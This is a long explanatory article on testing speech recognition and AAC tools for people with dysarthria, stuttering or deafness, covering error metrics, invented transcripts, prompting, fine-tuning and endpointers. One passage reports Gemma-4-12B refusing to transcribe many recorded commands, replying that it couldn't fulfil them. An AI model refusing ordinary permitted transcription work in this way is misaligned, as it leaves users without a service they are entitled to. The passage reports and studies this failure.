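Most services did about as well on mild dysarthria as recognisers do on typical speech. On severe dysarthria, the multimodal models' greater knowledge of language gave them no advantage, and the two best results came from conventional recognisers. Deepgram's medical version offered users no practical improvement over its ordinary one. These results are more than a year old, and companies change their services without renaming them, so a buyer should repeat the test before relying on these figures.

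The results for severe dysarthria clustered at the extremes. Across all eight services, 9.9% of transcripts were perfect and 27.8% had an error rate of 100%. An error rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the software consistently gets four words right in every ten. A speaker would notice many of the complete failures, but other errors are harder to spot, particularly for a listener who sees only the text. For example, GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", which is grammatical but has a different meaning.

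Alsayegh and Masood calculated the error rate for each utterance, capped it at 100% and averaged the results. The cap was justified because Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words in response to an eight-word sentence, which alone would have added more than 175 percentage points to the average over 284 utterances. But the cap gives a blank transcript and a 4,000-word one the same score, so a tester should count extremely long outputs separately.

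None of the services was fast enough for natural conversation, where designers often aim for a reply within 300 to 500 milliseconds. GPT-4o Mini took about 1.6 seconds per utterance and Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 13 seconds. AssemblyAI, the most accurate on severe dysarthria, took about 7 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for writing an email but not for talking to a shop assistant.

### What an average can hide

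Suppose a company has 100 users who all speak equally often. Ninety have mild dysarthria, eight have moderate dysarthria and two have severe dysarthria. The user numbers are invented, but the error rates come from the table. With AssemblyAI, the average error rate would be

$$\frac{90 \times 1.7 + 8 \times 18.2 + 2 \times 51.8}{100} \approx 4.0\%$$

The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 3.4%. Both averages are below the 5% mark for typical speech, so the company could report that its product works well for people with dysarthria. If it chose the service with the better average, it would pick GPT-4o, which is eight percentage points worse for the two people who have the most trouble.

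Grouping speakers by severity fixes this problem but leaves a smaller one, because a group's average can still hide differences between its speakers. The error rate averaged over the eight services was 49.3% for speaker M02 and 77.5% for speaker M04, both in the severe group. Some of that gap may be because the speakers didn't all read the same prompts.

Testing a product on four people with severe dysarthria can show that it fails badly for some people, but it gives little evidence about others with equally severe dysarthria. AssemblyAI's averages for the four were 36.3%, 48.1%, 56.1% and 64.8%. If one treats them as a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average across all such speakers runs from about 32% to 71%. The 284 utterances don't narrow this interval much, because more sentences from the same four people mostly improve the measurements of those four.

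The ranking of the services is just as uncertain. AssemblyAI beat Whisper by about one point overall, but Whisper did better for M01. Alsayegh and Masood rightly treat these comparisons as descriptive and run no significance tests on them. Someone choosing software for one person would learn more by testing it on recordings of a few dozen of that person's sentences.

### Default settings and prompts

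A multimodal model can take written instructions along with the audio, so its error rate depends partly on how the developer prompts it. Alsayegh and Masood tested the four multimodal models with no prompt and with three versions of a prompt. The full version said that the speech was dysarthric English, asked for a verbatim transcript and told the model not to guess at unclear words.

On severe dysarthria, the full prompt cut GPT-4o's error rate from 60.1% to 52.9% and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to 55.3%, mainly because the models switched to other languages less often. Without a prompt, GPT-4o produced fluent text in another language for 38 of the 284 severe utterances, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" came out as something close to Welsh. With any of the three prompts, this happened at most 11 times.

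A rough calculation suggests that language drift explains most, but perhaps not all, of GPT-4o's improvement. The prompt stopped the drift in between 27 and 38 utterances. If the error rate on those fell from 100% to the prompted average of 53%, the overall rate would drop by 4.5 to 6.3 points, compared with the actual drop of 7.2 points.

The instruction not to guess seems to have helped very little. GPT-4o's error rate was 53.1% without that sentence and 54.5% with a prompt of two short sentences. Developers may not be able to prevent guessing by forbidding it in the prompt.

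The Gemini models switched to another language at most twice under any condition, so the prompt had few such errors to prevent. With the full prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 65.7% to 68.3% on severe dysarthria and from 22.5% to 27.1% on moderate dysarthria. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse on severe dysarthria, but its error rate on mild dysarthria fell from 7.6% to 3.6%. The same prompt can therefore improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's, and its effect on a single model can differ in the same way between groups of speakers.

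The full prompt lowered GPT-4o's error rate for all four speakers with severely impaired speech, but a prompt with no effect would produce this result by chance one time in sixteen. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4o only matched Whisper, which had no prompt. Testers should report the default result as well as the prompted one, because most users will never see the prompt.

### Scores based on meaning

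Word error rate treats a harmless slip and a dangerous one alike, so researchers have tried to score meaning instead. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, such that words with similar uses get similar lists. For every word in the correct transcript it finds the most similar word in the output, and the average of these similarities is the recall, *R*. Matching in the other direction, from the output to the correct transcript, gives the precision, *P*. The score combines the two:

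$$\text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

SeMaScore is a newer measure designed for speech recognition. It aligns segments of the reference transcript with segments of the recognizer's transcript, then combines each segment's error rate with a score for how similar the two segments are in meaning.

On TORGO, both scores gave mostly the same information as the word error rate. The correlation between BERTScore and word error rate was −0.95, where −1 would mean that they ranked every transcript in exactly opposite order. It is negative because a high BERTScore is good and a high word error rate is bad. The correlation was weaker for mild dysarthria, at −0.62, mainly because most of those transcripts were perfect, which left few differences to rank.

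BERTScore added information in a small number of cases. Of 1,857 transcripts with a word error rate of at least 50%, 23 (1.2%) still had a BERTScore of 70 or more out of 100, so much of their meaning may have survived. Those transcripts are worth reading, but they don't change the assessment of any product.

A transcript can score high and still be unsafe. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who said "to Callier Center". One recogniser wrote "to calgary center" and another wrote "to cali or centers". Both scored 0.86 on BERTScore, although the first could send someone to the wrong city and the second would probably make a reader ask what the speaker meant. "Your your bullet" scored 0.84 on BERTScore as a transcript of "you're a bully". It scored only 0.37 on SeMaScore, but so harmless a change as writing "20 percent" for "twenty percent"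 lowered the SeMaScore to 0.63.

BERTScores from different studies may not be comparable either. Alsayegh and Masood rescaled theirs, so a transcript unrelated to the speech can score below zero, and the near-Welsh sentence got −26. Toyin and colleagues seem to have used the original scale, on which almost any two pieces of English score high, because nonsense gets high scores in their examples.

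Both measures also require a correct transcript for comparison, so the software can't use them to warn a user of errors while it is running. Neither measure replaces a direct check of critical details such as a dose.

### Invented text

Some errors bear no relation to anything the speaker said. The best-known evidence is in *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 short AphasiaBank recordings of 437 people, some with aphasia and some without, through Whisper. To find invented text, they ran the same audio twice, picked out transcripts that differed and were longer than the real speech, and checked them by hand.

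The transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a false family relationship. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, but the transcript included a "terror knife" and killings. The true rate was probably higher, because the method would miss an invention that was the same in both transcripts of a recording.

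Long pauses seem to be part of the cause. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no detectable speech 41% of the time, compared with 15% for the control group. Whisper predicts each word from the sound and the text it has already written. When there is little sound, it relies more on the text and continues with something plausible.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from people with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that a modified version of the model produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings but got stuck repeating text on ten of them.

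Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, and other products might have failed on different ones.

In a later study, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people checked the output of four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognisers on difficult recordings of business calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. Those rates are far above what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers picked audio on which the models disagreed. Many of the inventions were as short as "okay" or "thank you", but GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to judge severity, rated more than a quarter of each model's inventions as severe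 distortions of meaning.

Newer versions of Whisper still write text when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of background noise in an empty room, and for 89.9% of other sounds without speech. Zolkepli tested the model on its own, and a product that first filters out silence should do better.

Word error rate is a poor way to find invented text. Barański and colleagues found some in transcripts with an error rate as low as 6.25%, and BERTScore didn't separate it cleanly from ordinary mistakes either. When nobody speaks, word error rate is undefined, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. For such audio, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead counts how often the model outputs any text.

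A test on silent recordings should be paired with a test on real speech, because a model that rarely writes anything will score best on silence alone. One version of Whisper that a Malaysian company had retrained wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent recordings. But it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68% for the model it was based on, and it deleted 58% of the clips in which a word or sound was repeated. Deleting such clips would be a serious risk for people who stutter.

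Zolkepli got a better balance by training Whisper on silence together with spoken versions of the phrases it tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent recordings and recovered 83% of real phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real-world recordings without speech. None of these later studies reports separate rates for people with and without aphasia, so it is unknown whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2023 has closed.

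### Stuttered speech and its two correct transcripts

If someone says "I, I want to, um, go", two transcripts are defensible. A verbatim transcript keeps the repetition and the "um", while an intended transcript reads "I want to go". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki tested 11 freely available models on 3,430 recordings of interviews with people who stutter and scored each model against both kinds of transcript.

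The choice of transcript changed the ranking. Against the intended transcripts, Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest error rate, at 13.9%, followed by Whisper large-v3 at 16.1%. Against the verbatim transcripts, their rates rose to 22.0% and 25.0%, both higher than the 17.2% of an older type of Nvidia model that had ranked fifth on the intended transcripts, at 27.4%. The older model works mostly from the sound at each moment, so it tends to keep repetitions. Canary and Whisper also use the words they have already transcribed, which helps them remove repetitions.

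Error rates are higher on other recordings. Gulzar, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts*, measured an error rate of 31.1% for Whisper large-v3-turbo on German speech from stuttering therapy. Some of those speakers were using techniques that make speech more fluent but also unusual-sounding. The rate was 28.9% on English audiobook recordings with artificial stuttering. Averaging such figures into a single error rate for stuttering would be a mistake, because the language, the type of speech and the correct transcript all differ.

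In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists. The people who stutter generally found intended transcripts more useful, while the therapists preferred verbatim ones for assessment.

*Cripping AI* (2026) criticises captioning systems that remove stuttering by default, on the grounds that they treat fluent speech as better than stuttered speech. If speakers can choose whether captions include their stuttering, a tester should score each setting against the transcript it is supposed to produce.

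### Assistants that cut speakers off

Accurate recognition doesn't help if a voice assistant stops listening before the user has finished. A component called an endpointer detects the end of a request. During a block, a person who stutters is trying to speak but no sound comes out, and an endpointer that relies on silence will treat the block as the end of the request.

In a survey Apple describes, 36 of 59 people who stutter (61%) said being cut off was one reason they didn't use voice assistants more. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), a paper by Apple researchers, has the best measurements, based on commands and dictation recorded by 91 people who stutter. According to a summary of the paper on the website A11y Paradise, the standard endpointer (the component that detects when a speaker has finished) cut off 23.8% of their utterances, compared with a target of 3%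 for the general population.

Adjusting the endpointer reduced cut-offs by 79.1%, which would lower the rate from 23.8% to about 5%, but it added a wait of 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. Combined with changes to the recogniser and the removal of repeated words and fillers, the adjustment also lowered the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9%. Removing repetitions is an improvement only when the goal is to transcribe what the speaker intended to say.

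Waiting through pauses delays the assistant's replies for everyone. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulated an assistant for general Turkish speakers that replies after a fixed period of silence. To interrupt no more than 10% of the pauses within a person's turn, it had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn. The typical pause in that study lasted half a second, and a stuttering block can last much longer.

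Endpointers that use words as well as silence can do better than those that use silence alone. In *TurnBench* (2026), which again tested general speakers, detectors that relied only on sound responded too early too often, while several that used language stayed within the limit. An unfinished sentence is a good clue that the speaker means to go on, but that clue won't help someone who wants to say "Call Anna Maria" and blocks after "Call Anna", which is already a complete command.

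Few recent studies have measured how often assistants cut off people who stutter. Toyin and colleagues' 2026 survey found that people still complain about it, and that about 42% of respondents who stutter didn't use voice-based AI tools, but it didn't record cut-offs. A tester should count cut-offs separately from wrong words and report how long the assistant waits before cutting in. Leaving out cut-offs, or scoring only the part of the sentence that the assistant heard, would make the product look better than it is.

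### Deaf speakers

There is even less evidence on deaf people's speech. People who can't hear their own voice may produce unusual vowels, intonation and sound lengths, and developers train recognisers mostly on hearing speakers. *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition with Voices of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing* (2017) cites earlier work in which a recogniser had to identify only single digits. It got 13% wrong for deaf speakers who were hard to understand, and almost none for hearing speakers.

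In *Automatic Speech Recognition Services*, Glasser (2019) tested the commercial recognisers of the time on deaf and hard of hearing speakers and examined whether a custom vocabulary helped. A literature review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), describes a comparison of seven products, including Siri and Alexa, with two deaf people, one hard of hearing person and two controls. All of this work predates the multimodal models in the TORGO benchmark, so it can't be used to estimate how well current assistants understand deaf speakers.

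Results for dysarthria can't substitute for results on deaf people's speech, because the two differ from typical speech in different ways. Deaf speakers also vary in how well strangers can understand them, from easily to hardly at all. A buyer whose users include deaf people who speak will have to record some of them, have listeners rate each speaker's intelligibility, and report recognition results for each level.

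## Adapting speech recognition to a group or a single speaker

The easiest way to adapt a recogniser that fails on impaired speech is to give it a few lines of text describing the speaker. Training it on recordings of many people with speech impairments takes a large corpus and some computing time, but the eventual user doesn't have to do anything. Training it on one person takes hours of that person's speech, and speaking may exhaust them.

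Much of the evidence on prompts and group training comes from the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, which collects English speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke. Participants use their own devices at home to record themselves saying commands, reading sentences and answering questions. For some recordings, speech-language pathologists rate features such as intelligibility, harshness and pitch on seven-point scales, according to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026). The corpus is far larger than TORGO. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a model on about 950 hours of it from more than 1,100 people. Researchers must apply for access, and approval usually takes two to four weeks.

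### Telling the model about the speaker

A developer can describe the speaker's condition in more detail than the TORGO prompts did, hoping that the model adjusts. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, using 11,218 utterances from the Illinois corpus. They gave ten models the same recordings with different prompts. Some prompts only asked for a transcript, some included the speaker's diagnosis, and others included a fuller clinical profile that rated features such as imprecise consonants, slow rate and breathiness.

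None of the ten models made real use of the clinical details in the prompt. The error rates of four models changed by less than one percentage point. Five got significantly worse, including the reasoning version of Gemma-4-4B, whose error rate rose by 20 points, largely because it cut its transcripts short. Only Audio Flamingo 3 seemed to benefit, with its error rate falling from 49.5% to about 16%. With the simplest prompt, it often commented on the recording instead of transcribing it, and a longer prompt stopped this regardless of which clinical details it contained. Prompting similarly improved GPT-4o's results on TORGO, mostly by keeping it from switching to other languages.

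The researchers then tested whether the harm came from the clinical content or would have come from any extra text. On two models, they replaced the profile with another speaker's, or with random text or generic transcription instructions of the same length as the original. Another speaker's profile was no better than the correct one, random text did almost as much harm, and the instructions did the least. The models were reacting to the presence of text unrelated to the task, and the details about the speaker hardly mattered.

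Some of the failures would make a product useless. Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the utterances when the prompt included a clinical profile, up from 2.4% without one. It refused to transcribe 52% of short requests, such as commands to a digital assistant. It treated the recorded command as an instruction to itself and replied that it couldn't fulfil the request.

Only 21 of the study's utterances came from people with severe impairment, and all ten models were open-weight, which means anyone can download them. A good description might still help a leading commercial model with the hardest speech, but that would need testing.

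### What a capped error rate hides

Moure and colleagues scored the transcripts by the rules of the project's 2025 challenge, which Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, set out. Each utterance *i* has two correct transcripts *j*, a verbatim one and an intended one. The score takes whichever gives the lower error rate and caps it at 100%:

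$$\text{WER}_i = \min\left(1,\ \min_{j}\ \frac{S_{ij} + D_{ij} + I_{ij}}{N_{ij}}\right)$$

The overall rate is the average of these scores, with longer utterances counting for more.

As in the TORGO test, the cap gives a blank transcript the same score as a long invented one, although a reader can at least tell that something went wrong with the blank one. If a model transcribes one ten-word sentence perfectly and writes 50 unrelated words for another, its error rate is 250% without the cap and 50% with it.

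Moure and colleagues also measured the share of utterances whose error rate exceeded 100% before capping, since the cap hides these cases. Clinical prompts raised this share from 2.6% to as much as 8.3% for Voxtral-Small, and it reached 17.5% for the reasoning version of Gemma-4-4B. Some transcripts contained loops of repeated words, apparently because the profile had described a speaker who repeats himself.

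The formula also gives the same score to software that removes a stutter and software that keeps it, so a buyer can't use the score to find out which a product does. Longer utterances count for more, so a misheard "stop" affects the total no more than one wrong word in a long story.

### Fine-tuning on many speakers

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes a lot of computer memory, and a model fine-tuned on only a few hours of speech may memorize the recordings.

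Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids much of this. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted table is

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only *B* and *A*. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, but LoRA with *r* = 8 adjusts 16,000. The developer can add the correction to *W* afterwards, so the finished model runs no slower. The drawback is that such a small correction can represent only fairly simple changes.

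Moure and colleagues fine-tuned Voxtral-Small with LoRA on the same corpus and tested it only on speakers who were not in the training data. Its error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%, and that of the smaller Gemma-4-E2B fell from 30.2% to 20.4%. Training with clinical profiles lowered Voxtral-Small's error rate only slightly more, to 6.6%, and giving it the wrong person's profile made no measurable difference.

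The researchers are more hopeful about using profiles for the hardest utterances, those on which the audio-only model got over 40% of the words wrong. A profile cut Voxtral-Small's error rate on these by nearly 12 points, but slightly hurt accuracy on easy utterances. However, this pattern would appear between any two equally good models that make somewhat different mistakes, because one will usually look better on utterances chosen for the other's failures. Using profiles only for hard utterances would have lowered the overall error rate from 6.7% to 6.0%, but the researchers identified those utterances from the correct transcripts, which a product doesn't have.

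The 2025 challenge shows how well group training can work. Zheng and colleagues tested the entries on 50 people who were not in the training data, and excluded any sentences that appeared in it. Of 22 teams with valid results, 12 beat the baseline, an unmodified Whisper large-v2, which had an error rate of 17.82%. The winners, led by Kaito Takahashi of Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, got 8.11% with what he told the Speech Accessibility Project was "a simple approach". They fine-tuned Parakeet, a freely available Nvidia recogniser, on recordings cut into single sentences, then averaged the weights of several saved versions of the model.

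That 8.11% mostly reflects people with Parkinson's disease, who contributed about 76% of the test speech. The project was recruiting only people with Parkinson's when it made most of the recordings. The winning model's error rates varied widely among these speakers, averaging 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Since no rate can fall below zero, a spread that wide means a few people had far more errors than the average.

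The organisers also scored each transcript for meaning, combining logical consistency, BERTScore and similarity of sound, weighted to fit human ratings. This score agreed closely with the word error rate across the leading systems, but not on every sentence. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", which has an error rate of 20% but scored only 42 out of 100 for meaning. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% but scored 90.

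### The second challenge

The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced its second challenge, with a much better mix of speakers, as part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The hidden test sets contain speech from 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's. The main measure is now the character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters instead of words. Writing "tablet" for "tablets" counts as one error in seven characters instead of a wrong word. The challenge also has a track for live transcription, in which speed counts as well as accuracy.

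The organisers had not released the final results when Nguyen and colleagues described their entry in November 2026. On the first of two hidden test sets, their best system had a character error rate of 7.81% and a word error rate of 11.69%, compared with 15.26% and 21.53% for the official baseline. These results can't be compared with those from 2025 because the speakers are different.

Their live versions were nearly as accurate, with character error rates of about 8%. The faster ones ran on ordinary processors and delivered the final text a median of about half a second after the speaker stopped. The commercial services in the TORGO test took at least 1.6 seconds. With the faster versions, the delay may no longer rule out conversation.

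To see who gains from group training, Nguyen and colleagues also sorted 124 new speakers by how badly an unmodified Whisper large-v3 transcribed them, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. The table gives character error rates on sentences that were not in the training data.

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Parakeet before fine-tuning | Parakeet after fine-tuning | Share of errors removed |
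|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people whom recognisers understand least gained the most, but the software still got nearly a third of their characters wrong.

For new speakers, the fine-tuned model's error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had recorded for the training data and 6.4% on new sentences. Parakeet had done worse on the familiar sentences before fine-tuning, so they weren't easier in themselves. Other differences, such as length, explain some of the gap, but it remained after the researchers matched recordings for length. A vendor that tests its product on its own training prompts could therefore report less than half the errors that users will get.

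### Training on one person's speech

For speakers in the bottom row of that table, the remaining option is a personal model. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports the largest experiment. A German speaker with dysarthria caused by a viral brain disease read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours. Before training, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 128.4% on this speech. Training on 1.4 hours of recordings reduced the rate to 15.8%, and training on 22.5 hours reduced it to 10.7%. Training on all the recordings, including those from daily life, reduced it only to 9.7%.

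The model needed more training for everyday speech than for the fairy tales, where an hour and a half might be enough. The speaker also used the model through a phone app and sent back corrected transcripts. On these everyday recordings, the error rate was 38.0% after 1.4 hours of training, 16.1% after 22.5 hours, and 7.8% after training on all of the reading. These rates may be a little low, because the speaker was correcting the app's own transcripts, and any mistake left in would count as correct.

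Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, got useful results from much less data. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, recorded 765 samples of his own European Portuguese (3 hours and 22 minutes) and used LoRA to adapt Whisper large-v3 on a desktop Mac. His colleague Fernando Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing the training sentences, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4%.

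Huber and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA produced 15% to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning for the same amount of speech. The difference between the two speakers may explain this. Whisper already recognized most of Condado's words, so a small correction was enough, but it recognized almost none of the German speaker's words.

Two studies compared personal models with human listeners. Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, found that listeners and three off-the-shelf recognisers all had average error rates above 70% for a Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria. Personal models had lower error rates than the listeners, but still above 23%. The listeners got most of the words wrong, so doing better than them is a weak standard, and a transcript with nearly one error for every four words will often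 mislead a reader.

*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compares a personalised model with the assistants of its speaker, a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. Whisper large-v3 recognised none of the teenager's words. On 25 short clips, the personalised model had a character error rate of 57%, while four of the assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant, who had helped to prepare the recordings, had an error rate of 42%. The assistants could not read the teenager's lips or ask questions during the test, as they can in daily life. The speaker considers the system useful despite its errors.

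### Starting from a group model

A developer can combine the two kinds of training by first training a model on a group of speakers with dysarthria and then adapting it to one person. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Whisper-small and the eight TORGO speakers in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*. With group training first, a person needed to make only half as many recordings for about the same error rate. The rate was 36.4% with 128 recordings, compared with 37.0% with 256 recordings and no group training.

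That saving is uncertain. The researchers built seven group models for each speaker, setting aside a different person's recordings for checking each time. With all the available personal recordings, the combined approach averaged 36.5%, the same as personal training alone. The 32.6% they emphasise comes from the best results, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which group model to pick. Group training also didn't help the two speakers whose speech Whisper already recognised best. The corpus has only 132 minutes of usable speech, so the experiment is worth repeating with a group model trained on the Illinois recordings.

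### The work of recording

Reading for 92 hours is demanding, especially for someone who struggles to speak. The German speaker needed long breaks and said that the project would have been impossible without a tool for recording at home. *Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, an article in Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, describes Matthijs Valkering, a teaching assistant with dysarthria who travelled from Amsterdam for days of studio sessions. He said that "talking is very tiring," and the sessions yielded just over eight hours of usable speech.

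Boredom is a problem too. The Czech teenager called the reading sessions "a drag" and spoke of a sense of futility. Nadrchal and colleagues replaced most of them with conversations scripted by a language model about the teenager's interests. A synthetic voice played one character and the teenager repeated the other's lines. These sessions produced 420 words on average, compared with 230 for reading. Even so, the project took 137 sessions, or most of a year at about three a week.

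Synthetic speech may reduce the amount of recording a speaker has to do. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), a Hungarian case study, supplemented 21 minutes of real recordings with about ten hours of synthetic dysarthric speech. Leaving out the real recordings always made the results worse.

The choice of sentences to record also matters. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the error rate was only 0.75% when people repeated a sentence they had recorded themselves for training. Someone with little energy might therefore do best to record the 50 things they say most often. However, the training and test recordings came from the same sessions, so nobody yet knows how well this would work on another day. A model trained this way might also transcribe a new request as a familiar one, and a test of only the familiar phrases would miss that error.

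Making the recordings can itself benefit the speaker. Valkering and the German speaker both reported that their speech had improved, although neither study measured this. But any change in a person's speech, for better or worse, gradually puts the model out of date, so developers who offer personal training should say how often users will have to repeat it.

Privacy and convenience can also conflict. Huber and colleagues run their model on a cloud server so that the phone gets fast results. Condado keeps his recordings on his own computer. His app sends speech there and plays back a synthetic voice after an average of 1.85 seconds on the local network. He hears the voice too, so he can repeat himself if it gets something wrong, but by then the listener has heard the mistake. The German speaker's app shows the text first, so it can be corrected before the phone reads it aloud.

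Some recognition errors are harmless when a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. If Condado says "I want ice cream" and the software writes "I want I scream", half the words are wrong, but the spoken sentence still sounds right.

### Language models that repair or finish a message

Developers can also have a language model correct the transcript after recognition. The fourth-placed team in the 2025 challenge did this, with an error rate of 10.9%. Its system differed from the others in several ways, so it's unclear from the ranking whether the corrections helped. Moure and colleagues gave models an earlier transcript to improve, along with the clinical profile, and saw no consistent benefit.

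Repairing a transcript with a language model can make it more fluent but less accurate. Given only "how do you feel exercise", the model might well produce "how do you feel about exercise?", which sounds natural but isn't what the speaker asked. Moure and colleagues warn of such "hallucinated correction", particularly in devices that speak for the user.

Such devices belong to augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), methods that supplement or replace speech. AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while speakers produce 125 to 185. With some text interfaces, users manage only two words a minute, according to *It's Complicated* (2026). The moment for a joke has often passed by the time the user finishes composing it, and other people may mistake the delay for a lack of interest.

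Language models can speed this up by predicting words, building a sentence from a few keywords or expanding abbreviations. Even simple word prediction can slow a person down if the suggestions appear at the wrong time, as *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) notes. Expanding abbreviations saves more typing but requires more guessing. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) gives the example of "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which a system expands to "he wanted to go out and play". The same letters also fit "he went to get oranges and pears".

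How much of this guesswork people accept depends on the occasion. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) had five AAC users try four interfaces for making jokes during a conversation. Because timing mattered so much, the participants were willing to give up some control over the wording. A bad joke does little harm, so these results don't show that people would accept the same trade when talking to a doctor.

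*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) is a study of one person. Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user, fine-tuned a language model on seven months of his own messages and used its suggestions every day for three months. He composed 41.7 words a minute with the suggestions and 31.4 without. He rated his control over authorship at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and the helpfulness of the suggestions at 3.61.

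A one-third gain in speed with most of the control intact is a good result, but Weinberg designed the system for himself and types unusually fast for an AAC user. Someone who selects letters with their eyes might gain more speed but find it harder to reject a poor suggestion. Weinberg may also have accepted suggestions mainly for messages that were easy to predict, which would exaggerate their effect on speed.

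The ratings also don't reflect some of what the system changed. Weinberg avoided swear words and certain jokes because he knew the app was recording him, and he later removed other expressions that he didn't want the model to repeat. As a result, the model learned from language that was more polite than his usual speech. It also sometimes suggested intimate details from his life when he was with people who shouldn't hear them. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes a wider worry among AAC users and practitioners that AI will make users sound alike and make it harder to tell their words from the machine's.

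An AAC user can usually catch a bad suggestion by reading it before the device speaks it, but correcting a near miss may take so long that the user accepts it anyway. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that the suggestions are good or that the user is tired. *It's Complicated* recommends recording when people accept a "close-enough" prediction and when they feel compelled to edit it. A tester could also ask users to write some messages in full, at their own pace, before turning the suggestions on, and then compare those messages with what the device says to see how often the user's meaning changed.

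## Judging live captions by the ratings of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers

A deaf person watching live television can't review captions before they appear, the way an AAC user can review a suggested sentence, and usually can't hear the programme well enough to check them. Broadcasters, regulators and buyers use metrics to judge captions on viewers' behalf, but little research has tested whether viewers agree with the metrics. Thompson and colleagues at Gallaudet University found only one earlier study, with 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, that compared metrics with such viewers' ratings of television captions.

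### What ACE2 and NER add to word error rate

Unlike word error rate, the metrics ACE2 and NER weight errors by how much they matter.

ACE2 is the second version of Automated Caption Evaluation. It uses a language model to estimate how important each word is to its sentence and how much a wrong word differs in meaning from the right one. Leaving out "the" adds much less to the score than replacing the noun the sentence is about. A perfect transcript scores 0. Most others score up to 1 or a little more, though there is no upper limit.

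NER stands for number, edition and recognition. Its inventors designed it for re-speaking, in which the voice writer often condenses what the presenter says. Trained evaluators look for edition errors, where an altered caption no longer matches what the speaker meant, and recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". They grade each error by severity. If *N* is the number of words, and *E* and *R* are the weighted totals of the two kinds of error, then

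$$\text{NER score} = \frac{N - E - R}{N} \times 100$$

Captions that score 98 or more count as good.

| | Word error rate | ACE2 | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
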